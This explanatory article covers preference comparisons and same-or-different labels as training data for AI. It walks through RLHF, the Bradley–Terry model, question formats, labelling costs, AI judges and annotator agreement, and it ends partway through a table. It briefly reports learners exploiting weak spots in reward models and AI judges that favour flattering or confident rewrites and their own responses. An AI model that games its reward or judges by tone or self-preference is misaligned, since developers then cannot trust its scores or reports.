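# Pairwise human judgements as training signals for AI: preference comparisons and same-or-different labels

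## What pairwise judgements are and how they train a model

A pairwise judgement is an answer to a question about two items. AI developers use two kinds as training data. In a preference comparison, someone decides which item is better; in a same-or-different judgement, they decide whether the two count as the same in a stated respect. Developers use preference comparisons to steer chatbots and robots towards behaviour that people favour. They use same-or-different judgements to sort data into groups, shape how a model represents its inputs, or limit how differently a model may treat two similar cases. A person who makes these judgements is called an annotator, and a language model that makes them in a person's place is called an AI judge.

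Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of a preference comparison. A user's prompt (the text they send to a chatbot) says that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. An annotator reads two responses, each an output of a language model to that prompt, and picks one. The first response tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The second calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests doing one quick practice run and focusing on the one or two points that the audience should remember, and then tells the user to rest. In the simplest set-up, the developer learns only which response the annotator picked, not why they picked it or how much better it was.

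In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) show someone the records of two people, such as loan applicants Alice and Bob, and offer four answers: a fair decision must treat the two the same way, must treat Alice at least as well as Bob, must treat Bob at least as well as Alice, or may treat them differently without constraint. The first answer is a same-or-different judgement. The second and third put the applicants in order, which is closer to a preference comparison, so one questionnaire can collect both kinds of judgement.

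Whether two texts are the same is a separate question from whether they are equally good. Two responses can be equally good and share hardly a word, while two copies of a prescription can match except for one decimal point that makes one dangerous.

### Why ask about pairs at all

The usual reason for training on human judgements is that people can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that nobody can write down every behaviour a chatbot should show, because the judgements rest on tacit knowledge and small trade-offs, but people can look at an output and tell whether it is acceptable. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person can't easily demonstrate a movement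 to a robot whose body is nothing like a human one, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but a person can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

Fairness researchers make a similar argument. Jung and colleagues hold that people often cannot explain their idea of fairness but can identify particular cases as fair or unfair. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) says that experts find it difficult, if not impossible, to judge how similar two people are, but much easier to judge who is equally deserving.

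Some of this is assumed rather than measured. Christiano and colleagues report that people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, but only "in some domains". The 2019 paper on fair representations assumes that pairwise answers are easier to give, and Jung and colleagues qualify their claim with "we believe".

### From a choice between two responses to a trained chatbot

The standard route from preference comparisons to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For a chatbot it runs like this:

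1. A developer takes a language model that already follows instructions and has it write two responses to the same prompt.
2. An annotator picks the better response. The developer repeats this over many prompts and usually many annotators.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the choices. This is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and response together. Training raises the score of the response that the annotator chose relative to the one that the annotator rejected.
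4. The language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes new responses. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty on distance from the starting model keeps the policy from drifting too far.

Training uses a reward model because a reinforcement learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade. With a reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's account of that work, *Learning from human preferences*, reports 900 bits of feedback for the backflip. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so that means at least 900 choices.

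In the robot experiments, the robot produced clips, people compared recent ones, and the reward model updated, all at the same time. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons improved performance and stopped the learner from exploiting weak spots in the reward model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 language model whose recipe became standard, one stage at a time. According to Lambert, it used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In 2026, RLHF is one stage among several. Developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and this takes a growing share of their computing.

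Getting from choices to scores takes a rule for how a difference in score shows up in what people choose. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item $i$ has one score $r_i$ and the chance that it beats item $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Suppose that the warm response to the panicking user scores 1.35 and the blunt one 0.50. The difference is 0.85, $e^{-0.85}$ is about 0.427, and $1/1.427$ is about 0.70. The warm response should therefore win about 70% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1.7, twice as large, gives about 85%. (How a developer finds the scores that best fit thousands of choices is a matter for the section on turning comparisons into scores.)

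A 70% chance that the warm response is preferred can mean that 70 in 100 annotators always prefer it, or that every annotator prefers it seven times in ten. The formula does not distinguish between these cases. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared view.

The formula also doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the difference at 0.85 and the predicted choice unchanged. A score of 1.35 on its own therefore doesn't show whether a response is good or merely less bad than its rival. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can even differ between prompts, so the comparisons don't show that a response with score 2 to one prompt is better than a response with score 1 to another.

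For training the policy, this turns out to be harmless. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues work through, where the policy can take any form at all, the best policy gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. An added constant multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor and cancels. The gaps between scores do not cancel. With $\beta=1$, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the warm response against the blunt one by about 2.3; with $\beta=5$ it multiplies them by about 70. A small error in a score difference can become a large change in what the chatbot writes.

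### From "the same" to groups, constraints and representations

Same-or-different judgements have no single standard pipeline. One well-studied use is in clustering, which groups items by similarity without labels. If an annotator says that two photographs show the same person, the algorithm receives a must-link constraint, which tells it to put them in the same group. If the annotator says "different", it receives a cannot-link constraint, which tells it to keep them apart. Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues (2001) built these constraints into k-means, a clustering algorithm, in *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge*. They report better accuracy on six data sets with artificial constraints, and "dramatic" gains on the practical problem of finding the lanes of a road from GPS traces.

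Some same-or-different labels follow from others, so nobody has to be asked for them. *Semi-Supervised Constrained Clustering* (González-Almagro, Peralta and colleagues, 2023) explains that if photograph A must be grouped with B, and B with C, then A must be grouped with C. Two "different" labels don't determine the third in this way. If A and B show different people, and so do B and C, then A and C may show the same person or two different ones.

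Even a complete set of same-or-different answers determines only the groups, not their names. If the answers divide nine photographs into three groups, they don't show which group is Maria, and all six ways of assigning three names to the groups fit the answers equally well.

A developer can also use a judgement about Alice and Bob directly to train a classifier, without any groups. The method of Jung and colleagues turns "treat them the same way" into two requirements, that Alice's chance of approval should not fall below Bob's and that Bob's should not fall below Alice's. Both hold only if the chances are equal, so the method allows some slack. If the classifier approves Alice with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.5, and the developer tolerates a gap of 0.1, the remaining 0.2 counts as a violation. Training looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors while keeping the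 average violation under a set limit.

These constraints leave many decisions open. A bank would treat Alice and Bob exactly alike whether it refused everyone or approved everyone. Jung and colleagues chose this deliberately. They ask people how applicants should fare relative to each other, and use ordinary labelled data on who repaid to determine who should get the loan.

Annotators can judge only a sample of pairs, but the trained model has to handle cases that none of them saw. The 2019 paper on fair representations addresses this by linking every two people whom the judges consider equally deserving in a "fairness graph". The method then learns to represent each person as a list of numbers that reflects both these links and the person's own data. It can represent a new applicant from the usual data alone, without any human judgement. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language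 Processing* (2022) applies a related idea to text. Participants judged whether a classifier for toxic language ought to treat two texts alike, and the researchers trained another classifier to identify such pairs. This second classifier replaces the annotator on pairs that nobody judged, much as a reward model does for preferences. The participants disagreed substantially about which pairs called for equal treatment, so it is unclear whose standard such a model learns.

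Some questions mix the two kinds of judgement. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns a measure of similarity between people from triplets, which are questions of the form "is A more like B or more like C?". The method models the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating each one as a contest between B and C over which is closer to A.

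### Where the methods come from

Psychologists studied pairwise judgements long before anyone used them to train computers. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which deals with qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that each specimen sets off some reaction in the observer, that the reactions to two specimens differ when one seems better ("at least on this occasion"), and that the specimens have differing amounts of one attribute, which he called the psychological continuum. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked on it before them. González-Almagro and colleagues trace constrained clustering, which uses same-or-different labels, back to 1953, when Frank Harary drew networks of people with a plus for each pair who liked one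 another and a minus for each pair who did not. Wagstaff and Cardie named the method in 2000, and the k-means version followed a year later. Christiano and colleagues combined the Bradley–Terry formula with deep neural networks in 2017, for Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers applied the approach to language models from 2019, and it became widely known when OpenAI named RLHF as the training method behind ChatGPT.

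### Two assumptions: transitivity and separability

Thurstone's continuum is a line, so the items on it have an order. Developers who train on preference comparisons also expect an ordering, while those who cluster on same-or-different judgements expect a division into groups. Both require the relation between items to be transitive, meaning that if A has that relation to B, and B has it to C, then A has it to C.

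Flat-hunting shows how it fails. Flat A costs £900 a month and is small, B costs £950 and is larger, and C costs £1,000 and is larger still. Someone who shrugs off a difference of £50 picks B over A for the space, and C over B for the same reason. Between A and C the difference is £100, which this person does notice, and so they pick A. That gives C over B, B over A and A over C, a cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce it, because a number cannot be both above and below another. (Whether real data contain many such cycles, and what to do about them, comes later.)

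Same-or-different labels for the same flats can conflict. If £900 and £950 count as the same rent, and so do £950 and £1,000, then must-link constraints put all three rents in one group, although the flat-hunter would say that £900 and £1,000 are different. If that last answer is added as a cannot-link constraint, no grouping satisfies all three constraints.

Limits on score gaps handle this better than groups do, because small allowed gaps can add up. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) gives an example in which four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and neighbours may differ by at most 1/3. Every neighbouring pair meets the limit, but the people at the two ends are as far apart as the scale allows. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the annotators meant by "similar", which their answers about neighbours don't show.

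The other assumption is separability, which means that one part or feature of an item can be judged without knowing the rest. This assumption fails for chairs and desks. A tall chair is better than a low one at a tall desk but worse at a low desk, so nobody can rank the chairs without knowing the height of the desk.

Christiano and colleagues assume a form of separability when they score a clip. Their reward model scores each moment of the one- or two-second clip separately and adds up the scores. A landing therefore gets the same score whether or not a full turn came before it, unless the robot's state at that moment reflects the turn. (For the Atari games, each score can depend on the preceding four observations, which loosens the assumption a little.) Reward models for chatbots usually give one score to the whole response. The warm opening and the advice after it can then count together,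 but the score does not show which of them led the annotator to prefer the response.

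## Choosing what to ask, whom to ask and what it costs

A developer who wants to know more than which response an annotator picked has to ask a different question. The annotator who read the two replies to the panicking user could also have called them a tie, said the warm one was much better, or rated it six out of seven. These answers usually take a little longer to give than a bare choice, and they are useful for different things.

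### What the developer learns from each kind of answer

One way to compare question formats is to count the bits of information an answer can carry. An answer that picks one of $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and it carries that much only if the options are equally likely and the annotator makes no mistakes.

| Question | Options | Most bits | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
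| Which is better? (forced choice) | 2 | 1 | How much better, and whether the annotator saw any difference |
| Which is better, or is it a tie? | 3 | 1.58 | How much better |
| Is A much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse? | 5 | 2.32 | Whether two annotators mean the same by "much" |
| Are these the same or different? | 2 | 1 | How different they are, and which is better |
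| Which two of these three are most alike? | 3 | 1.58 | Whether even those two count as the same |
| How good is this one, from 1 to 7? | 7 | 2.81 | Whether one annotator's 5 is another's 3 |
| What would you pay to get the better one? | Any amount | No fixed limit | Whether the annotator would really pay it |

Forced choice is the simplest format, but it works worst on pairs that look alike. An annotator who sees no difference still has to pick, and in the data the guess looks the same as a firm preference. In a robotics experiment in *DAPPER* (2025), people compared two robot behaviours, one of which was correct according to a fixed target, and were allowed to answer that they couldn't tell. On the most similar pairs, they gave that answer about 60% of the time, and when they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed whenever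 they saw no difference, only about 62% of their answers on those pairs would have been right (half of the 60%, plus 80% of the other 40%).

A tie option keeps such guesses out of the data. Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, has one. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) gave people a "skip" button instead. In training, a tie is evidence that the two scores are close, whereas a skip provides no evidence about the scores.

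A graded choice also records how strong the preference is. Lambert describes it as the most common way to collect comparisons, often on the five-point scale in the table. Anthropic's early work on chatbots used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Anthropic and other developers have often reduced the graded answers to "A won" or "B won" before training the reward model, which cuts the information in each answer from up to three bits to one.

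A same-or-different answer can carry up to one bit of information, but it usually carries much less because most random pairs are different. If a collection shows ten people equally often, about one pair in ten shows the same person, and the average answer carries 0.47 bits. (The section on groups and constraints covers how many of these questions a full grouping takes.) Asking which two of three photographs are most alike avoids that problem and gives two facts per answer. If the annotator picks A and B, then A is closer to B than to C, and B is closer to A than to C. But the annotator would pick a pair even if the photographs showed three different people, so the developer can't turn the answer into a must-link constraint.

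An annotator can also rank more than two items at once. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) treats a longer list as a higher-capacity channel between the person and the machine. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so one ranking can carry up to 4.58 bits, and it settles all six pairs. The annotator reads four responses, whereas six separate comparisons would require twelve readings. However, the other items in the list can affect the order of any two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had AI judges rank three responses and then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on where the replaced response stood in the list.

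### When a comparison beats a rating

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes ratings, where a person judges a single piece of behaviour, from comparisons, where a person judges several relative to one another. The main argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose a generous annotator gives good responses a 5 and poor ones a 4, while a strict annotator gives them a 3 and a 2. If the generous annotator rates the poor response and the strict one rates the good response, the poor response gets the higher score, 4 to 3. Either annotator would choose the good response if they compared the two directly.

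Ratings also can't distinguish between the best items once they all have full marks. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) review the debate in *The Benefits of Diversity* and report that most published work favours comparisons. They know of only one paper that argues the opposite. They also grant that ratings are quicker to give and far more abundant, since one click on one item is enough.

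With AI judges, scoring responses separately can work better than comparing them in pairs. Tripathi and colleagues took open-ended questions on which an AI judge had already chosen between two responses. They told another model to rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing the content, then asked the judge again. In pairwise comparison, the judge changed its choice in about 35% of cases. When it scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the order changed in only about 9%. Some of these changes may not be mistakes, since tone can reasonably count as part of the quality of an answer to an open-ended question.

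A stricter test in the same study used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check. When both responses followed the rules, pairwise judges were allowed to declare a tie but did so only 2% to 7% of the time, while separate scoring gave the two responses equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. A judge that gives every response the same score would also pass this test. But when one response broke one or two rules and sounded confident, separate scoring still ranked the response that followed the rules first about as often as before, while the accuracy of pairwise judging fell sharply.

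The judges were four open models from 2024, the criterion was mostly instruction following, and no human annotators took part. The results are a good reason to have an AI judge score responses separately when the criterion is definite, but they are weak evidence about which format suits people.

### When a comparison hides too much

A choice between two responses doesn't show how much better one is, so it is a poor guide when the developer has to weigh one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical question, an improvement worth 100 on some scale. Model B is better on the other two prompts by 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A's total improvement is 100, compared with 0.4 for B.

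They prove that no training method can always get this right from choices alone. Two developers might agree on the better response to every prompt, but one cares more about the medical prompt and the other about the rest. Their comparison data are identical, so any method that uses only those data gives both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve this, even though it produces gaps between scores as well as an order, because it bases those gaps on how consistently people choose, not on how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both comparisons come out near 100%, so the formula gives them similar gaps.

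Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked for amounts of money. Their labellers put the better response on top and stated the most they would spend to get it in place of the worse one. One labeller gave a full answer about data structures a value of 6.34 over a response that consisted of a spreadsheet error message. For two adequate explanations of "nuclear family", the difference was 0.13. If $w$ is the stated amount for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$, training looks for scores that minimise

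$$\sum \big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2 .$$

Nobody paid anything, and some labellers gave amounts relative to a reference improvement rather than in money. To make the amounts comparable across labellers, the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by how widely they varied. This assumes something about how strongly different people feel, which the section on combining judgements covers.

The resulting data set, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, who earned about $15 an hour. The labellers estimated informally, without timing, that stating an amount made each item take 6% to 10% longer. Even an increase several times larger would be modest if the amounts are useful.

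The researchers trained one model on the amounts that labellers stated and another on only their choices. They then compared the score gaps implied by each model with the amounts stated for pairs outside the training data. The mean squared difference was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. The test clearly favours that model, which was trained to predict amounts. The result does suggest that the amounts follow a pattern a model can learn, and that Bradley–Terry gaps are a poor substitute for them, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot gets better.

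A small experiment bears on it more directly. Labellers judged responses to three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed only on those prompts. Training on amounts favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on bare choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts led to the right model 44 times and the choices 16 times. These add up to more than 48 because either model counted as right when a labeller was indifferent.

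In full training on the real data, the advantage was much less clear. The model trained on amounts favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of test pairs, and the model trained on bare choices did so in 51.1%, where chance is 50%. Weighting each pair by the stated amount gives 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, the model trained on bare choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. The results also depended heavily on the training setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Across three values of this setting, the unweighted figure for the model trained on amounts ranged from 34% to 65%. A separate simulation gave a much larger gain, but its labels were exact score differences with no human error.

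### Getting at strength without asking for a number

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, propose a question that avoids numbers altogether, which they call a distinguishability query. The annotator sees two pairs of clips, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better clip in that pair only. If the pair A and B is easier than the pair C and D, the developer infers that

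$$|r_A-r_B|>|r_C-r_D|.$$

Such an answer has four possible outcomes, so it carries up to two bits, and the annotator never has to decide the harder pair. Feng and colleagues expect this to take less mental effort, and their results suggest faster learning from less data, particularly in classical control tasks. The annotator does have to look at four clips. That hardly matters when each lasts a second or two, but reading four long essays would take much more work. The inference also assumes that people find a pair easy because the difference in quality is large, but a response with one spelling mistake is easy to tell from a corrected copy even though the difference in quality is small.

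Another option is to collect both comparisons and ratings. Fageot and colleagues put them on one scale by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. Items that score above the imaginary item's score, $\theta_0$, tend to get favourable ratings. The method learns $\theta_0$ along with its other parameters.

They tested this on simulated data with a fixed budget. When ratings and comparisons cost the same, pairs were chosen at random and every item mattered equally, mixing the two did not help, and comparisons alone did slightly better. Mixing helped once they made comparisons more expensive, gave more weight to getting the best items right, and used the ratings first to decide which items to compare. In one such setting, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating. At the largest budget, the weighted correlation between estimated and true scores was about 0.6 with either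 ratings or comparisons alone and over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each at least 10% of the budget did about equally well.

The reasoning behind the result is sound, since cheap ratings eliminate the poor items and the more expensive comparisons are used to rank the good ones. The size of the gain is harder to trust because that budget would buy 1,000 ratings for each of the 100 items, the gains shrank with smaller budgets, and the simulated answers came from the same kind of model that the method assumes.

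### Which pairs are worth asking about

A developer can also save money by choosing the pairs well. One method is to train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which they disagree most. However, the experiments in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* showed that such pairs often look identical to people. Besides adding the skip button, the researchers included more random pairs so that annotators would see fewer identical-looking pairs.

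*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) favours a measure called mutual information, which takes the annotator's difficulty into account. It is the developer's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew the true scores:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid\text{scores})\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits in an answer.

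Suppose a developer has two equally likely guesses about what people want. On a clear pair of clips, people would choose A 90% of the time under one guess and 10% of the time under the other, so the answer gives 0.53 bits of information about which guess is right. On a pair that people can barely tell apart, the figures might be 60% and 40%, and the answer gives 0.03 bits, about an eighteenth as much. In both cases the developer is completely unsure beforehand which clip will win, so a method that uses only this uncertainty can't distinguish the two pairs.

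Two recent robotics methods deliberately look for clear pairs. *DAPPER* selects pairs that people should be able to distinguish. *CLARIFY* (2025) learns a representation that puts good and poor clips far apart, then asks about distant pairs. In its experiments with people, the chosen pairs were easier to distinguish and labelling became more efficient. This approach has a limit, because a pair can be so clear that the developer already knows the answer.

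### People, AI judges and their prices

Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. (His example of a judge is GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer one that reasons at length before it answers may cost more.) For a project with 50,000 pairs and three labels on each, that gives:

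| Who labels | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 150,000 | $150,000 to $1.5 million or more |
| AI judge only | 150,000 | Under $1,500 |
| AI judge on every pair, people on 10% of pairs as well | 150,000 AI and 15,000 human | $15,000 to $150,000 or more, plus under $1,500 |

The CardinalPrefs labellers earned $15 an hour, and at that rate $1 pays for four minutes of work. If each label takes that long, the human-only project would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person.

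A third label from an AI judge also adds less than a third label from a person. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. Three people who make occasional mistakes will mostly make them on different pairs, so a majority vote corrects many of the errors. An AI judge that favours confident responses will favour them all three times. The money is better spent on showing the judge each pair in both orders or on asking several different models, though a bias that the models share will remain. Lambert also notes that AI judges tend to prefer their own responses, which matters when the same model writes and judges them.

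### Dividing the work

The mixed budget in the table assumes somebody knows which 10% of pairs to send to people. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest attempts to combine the two kinds of annotator. They started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public data sets, and ended with 26 million they considered good enough for training.

In the first stage, people labelled a small set under a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. AI judges labelled a larger set. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked in the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong.

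The number of similar pairs the researchers fetched depended on $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the response people had chosen. If the model was wrong, with $p$ at or below 0.5, they fetched up to eight. If it was right, they fetched $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a $p$ of 0.6 led to four new pairs and a $p$ of 0.9 to one. Several AI models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the researchers combined the models' answers. They ran this loop eight times and collected about a million pairs.

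The second stage covered the tens of millions of remaining pairs and involved no people. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified labels helped select which pairs to keep. New human checks therefore covered at most about one pair in forty. A reward model used as a filter may keep data that share its own mistakes, and the model trained on human labels is meant to reduce that risk.

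One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Liu and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time and concluded that the human labels, the examples for the AI judges and the strict protocol all contributed.

Liu and colleagues sent the reward model's weak spots to AI judges rather than to people, and used people to provide examples and a test. Lambert reports that early studies found AI labels could replace human ones entirely, especially on chat tasks. Later work with broader tests, including reasoning, got the best results by sending a set of challenging items to people and most of the rest to AI judges.

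An AI judge may be unsure about a "challenging" pair for two reasons. It may lack a fact that the answer depends on, and then a person with a search engine can help. Or the two responses may be about equally good. People will struggle with such pairs too, as they did with the similar robot behaviours, and the developer would pay up to $10 for a guess. A tie option at least lets people mark these pairs.

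### How much human comparison developers still buy

Developers can now get training signal from several sources that are cheaper than human comparisons. They can generate some preference pairs without asking anyone to judge them. Lambert describes prompting a model for a poem about a goldfish, once with the rule that every sentence must start with "g" and once without it. The poem written under the rule becomes the preferred one. In mathematics, developers can similarly pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and mark the correct answer as preferred.

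Rubrics extend this to tasks without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, often written by a language model. An AI judge checks one response against each criterion. Lambert gives an example for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its ten criteria range from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to engaging language, so ten small absolute ratings replace one comparison. Developers began using rubrics in late 2024, and Lambert considers them established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

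Developers still buy human comparisons. Lambert says that AI-generated data have "largely won" for the example responses that models learn to imitate. He calls the picture more mixed for preference data, because academic studies find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, yet the leading developers still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA, for instance, has trained its Nemotron models on a mixture of human preferences from the data company Scale AI and feedback from language models. Many smaller teams skip human data and use AI labels or somebody else's reward model.

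How much human preference data the leading developers buy isn't public. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The academic finding and the industry's behaviour could both be right, because public benchmarks may not measure what the companies pay for, such as fine control over how a product behaves. But Lambert notes that nobody has studied whether human data provide that control. The companies could also be paying out of habit.

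### Are pairwise judgements cheap?

The cost of each answer depends almost entirely on how long the items take to read. A choice between two clips of a robot is quick. Comparisons took far longer in *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a language model that answered questions using a web browser. An annotator first read the question and flagged it if it made no sense or nobody should answer it. The annotator then read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and completed several more steps. Recording only which answer was better would yield one bit of information from all this work.

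Once an annotator has read a pair, further questions about it cost little. This is the best argument for asking for graded answers and stated amounts. If stating an amount makes a $1 label take 8% longer, and the price rises in proportion, the amount adds eight cents.

The price per usable bit is higher than the price per answer, because annotators make mistakes. On a small shared set, the CardinalPrefs labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. (How to measure agreement properly is the subject of the next section.) If every pair has a right answer, and two equally accurate people err independently, agreement of 67% means that each is right about 79% of the time. When both responses are equally likely to be the better one beforehand, such an answer carries

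$$1-H(0.79)\approx 0.26 \text{ bits}.$$

A $1 label then costs nearly $4 per bit, and a $10 label nearly $40.

Under the same assumptions, the majority of three labels on one pair is right about 89% of the time and carries 0.49 bits. Labelling three different pairs once each costs the same and yields 0.78 bits in total. A developer who only wants the most information for training should therefore often label more pairs once each. Whitfill and Slocum did this with their training data and kept a small overlapping set to check agreement. An AI judge with the same accuracy would cost under four cents per bit if its errors were independent, but a biased judge's errors are not.

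Human comparisons are expensive per finished model. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, which buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels at his prices, as a smaller one. The data company delivers the labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the developer expects to discard a good part of the early ones while both sides work out what they want. If the developer discards 30% of all the labels, each remaining one costs 43% more than its list price. The data is meant to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week, but it doesn't always do so.

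Preference labels also go out of date. Lambert reports that preference data work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer can't simply buy one large set and reuse it for years. Meta went through 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. Developers also have to book annotators for mathematics and programming weeks ahead, and if the training software isn't ready when the data arrive, the data may be out of date before anyone uses them. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model.

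## Measuring how reliable the answers are

Developers can check how reliable a preference label is by giving the same pair to several annotators and counting how often they agree. They can also ask one annotator the same question again later, change the order of the responses or the wording of the question, or alter the recorded answer and see whether the annotator notices. Most data sets allow only the comparison between annotators, because the same person rarely judges a pair twice.

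### Agreement between annotators

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same answer. It flatters people who guess, since two coin tosses match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce if both annotators gave each answer as often as before but ignored the content. Suppose that two annotators agree on 70% of pairs and that each picks the left-hand response half the time. Chance alone gives 50%, so kappa is $(0.7-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.4$. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

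As in the earlier estimate for the CardinalPrefs labellers, agreement also shows how accurate annotators are if every pair has a right answer and equally accurate people err independently. Two annotators who are each right with probability $p$ on every pair agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.7,$$

which gives $p\approx 0.82$. A majority of three such annotators is right with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$, or about 91%.

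This calculation fails when annotators make the same errors. Suppose a confident tone misleads every annotator on 15% of the pairs, and their errors on the rest are independent. If they still agree 70% of the time, each annotator is right on only about 66% of pairs, and a majority vote of three is right on about 74%. Adding annotators can't raise the majority's accuracy above 85%, because they are all wrong on the same 15%.

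Pairs that differ in difficulty cause another problem. If the better response is obvious on 40% of pairs and everyone guesses on the other 60%, agreement is again 70%. Each annotator is right 70% of the time, and so is the majority, because a vote among guesses is another guess. The same agreement figure therefore fits a majority that is right 91%, 74% or 70% of the time. (Annotators can also agree and all be mistaken, which comes up under checking the trained model.)

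Agreement in real preference data is often lower than in these examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed individual annotators' answers from two data sets previously released only with combined answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived 12,000 preferences from the differences between paired responses' ratings.

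Because the answers were graded, Zhang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which counts a clash between "A is much better" and "B is much better" more heavily than a difference of one step:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\text{average squared gap between two annotators' answers}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}.$$

The agreement score was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, meaning that the squared gaps between annotators' ratings were 73% and 61% as large as chance would produce.

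They also counted pairs with diverging preferences, where annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

These shares alone don't show that people want different things. Four annotators with identical tastes who each picked the wrong response by accident 10% of the time would disagree on 34% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore went through samples of diverging pairs by hand to look for causes, and a pair could have more than one.

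| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
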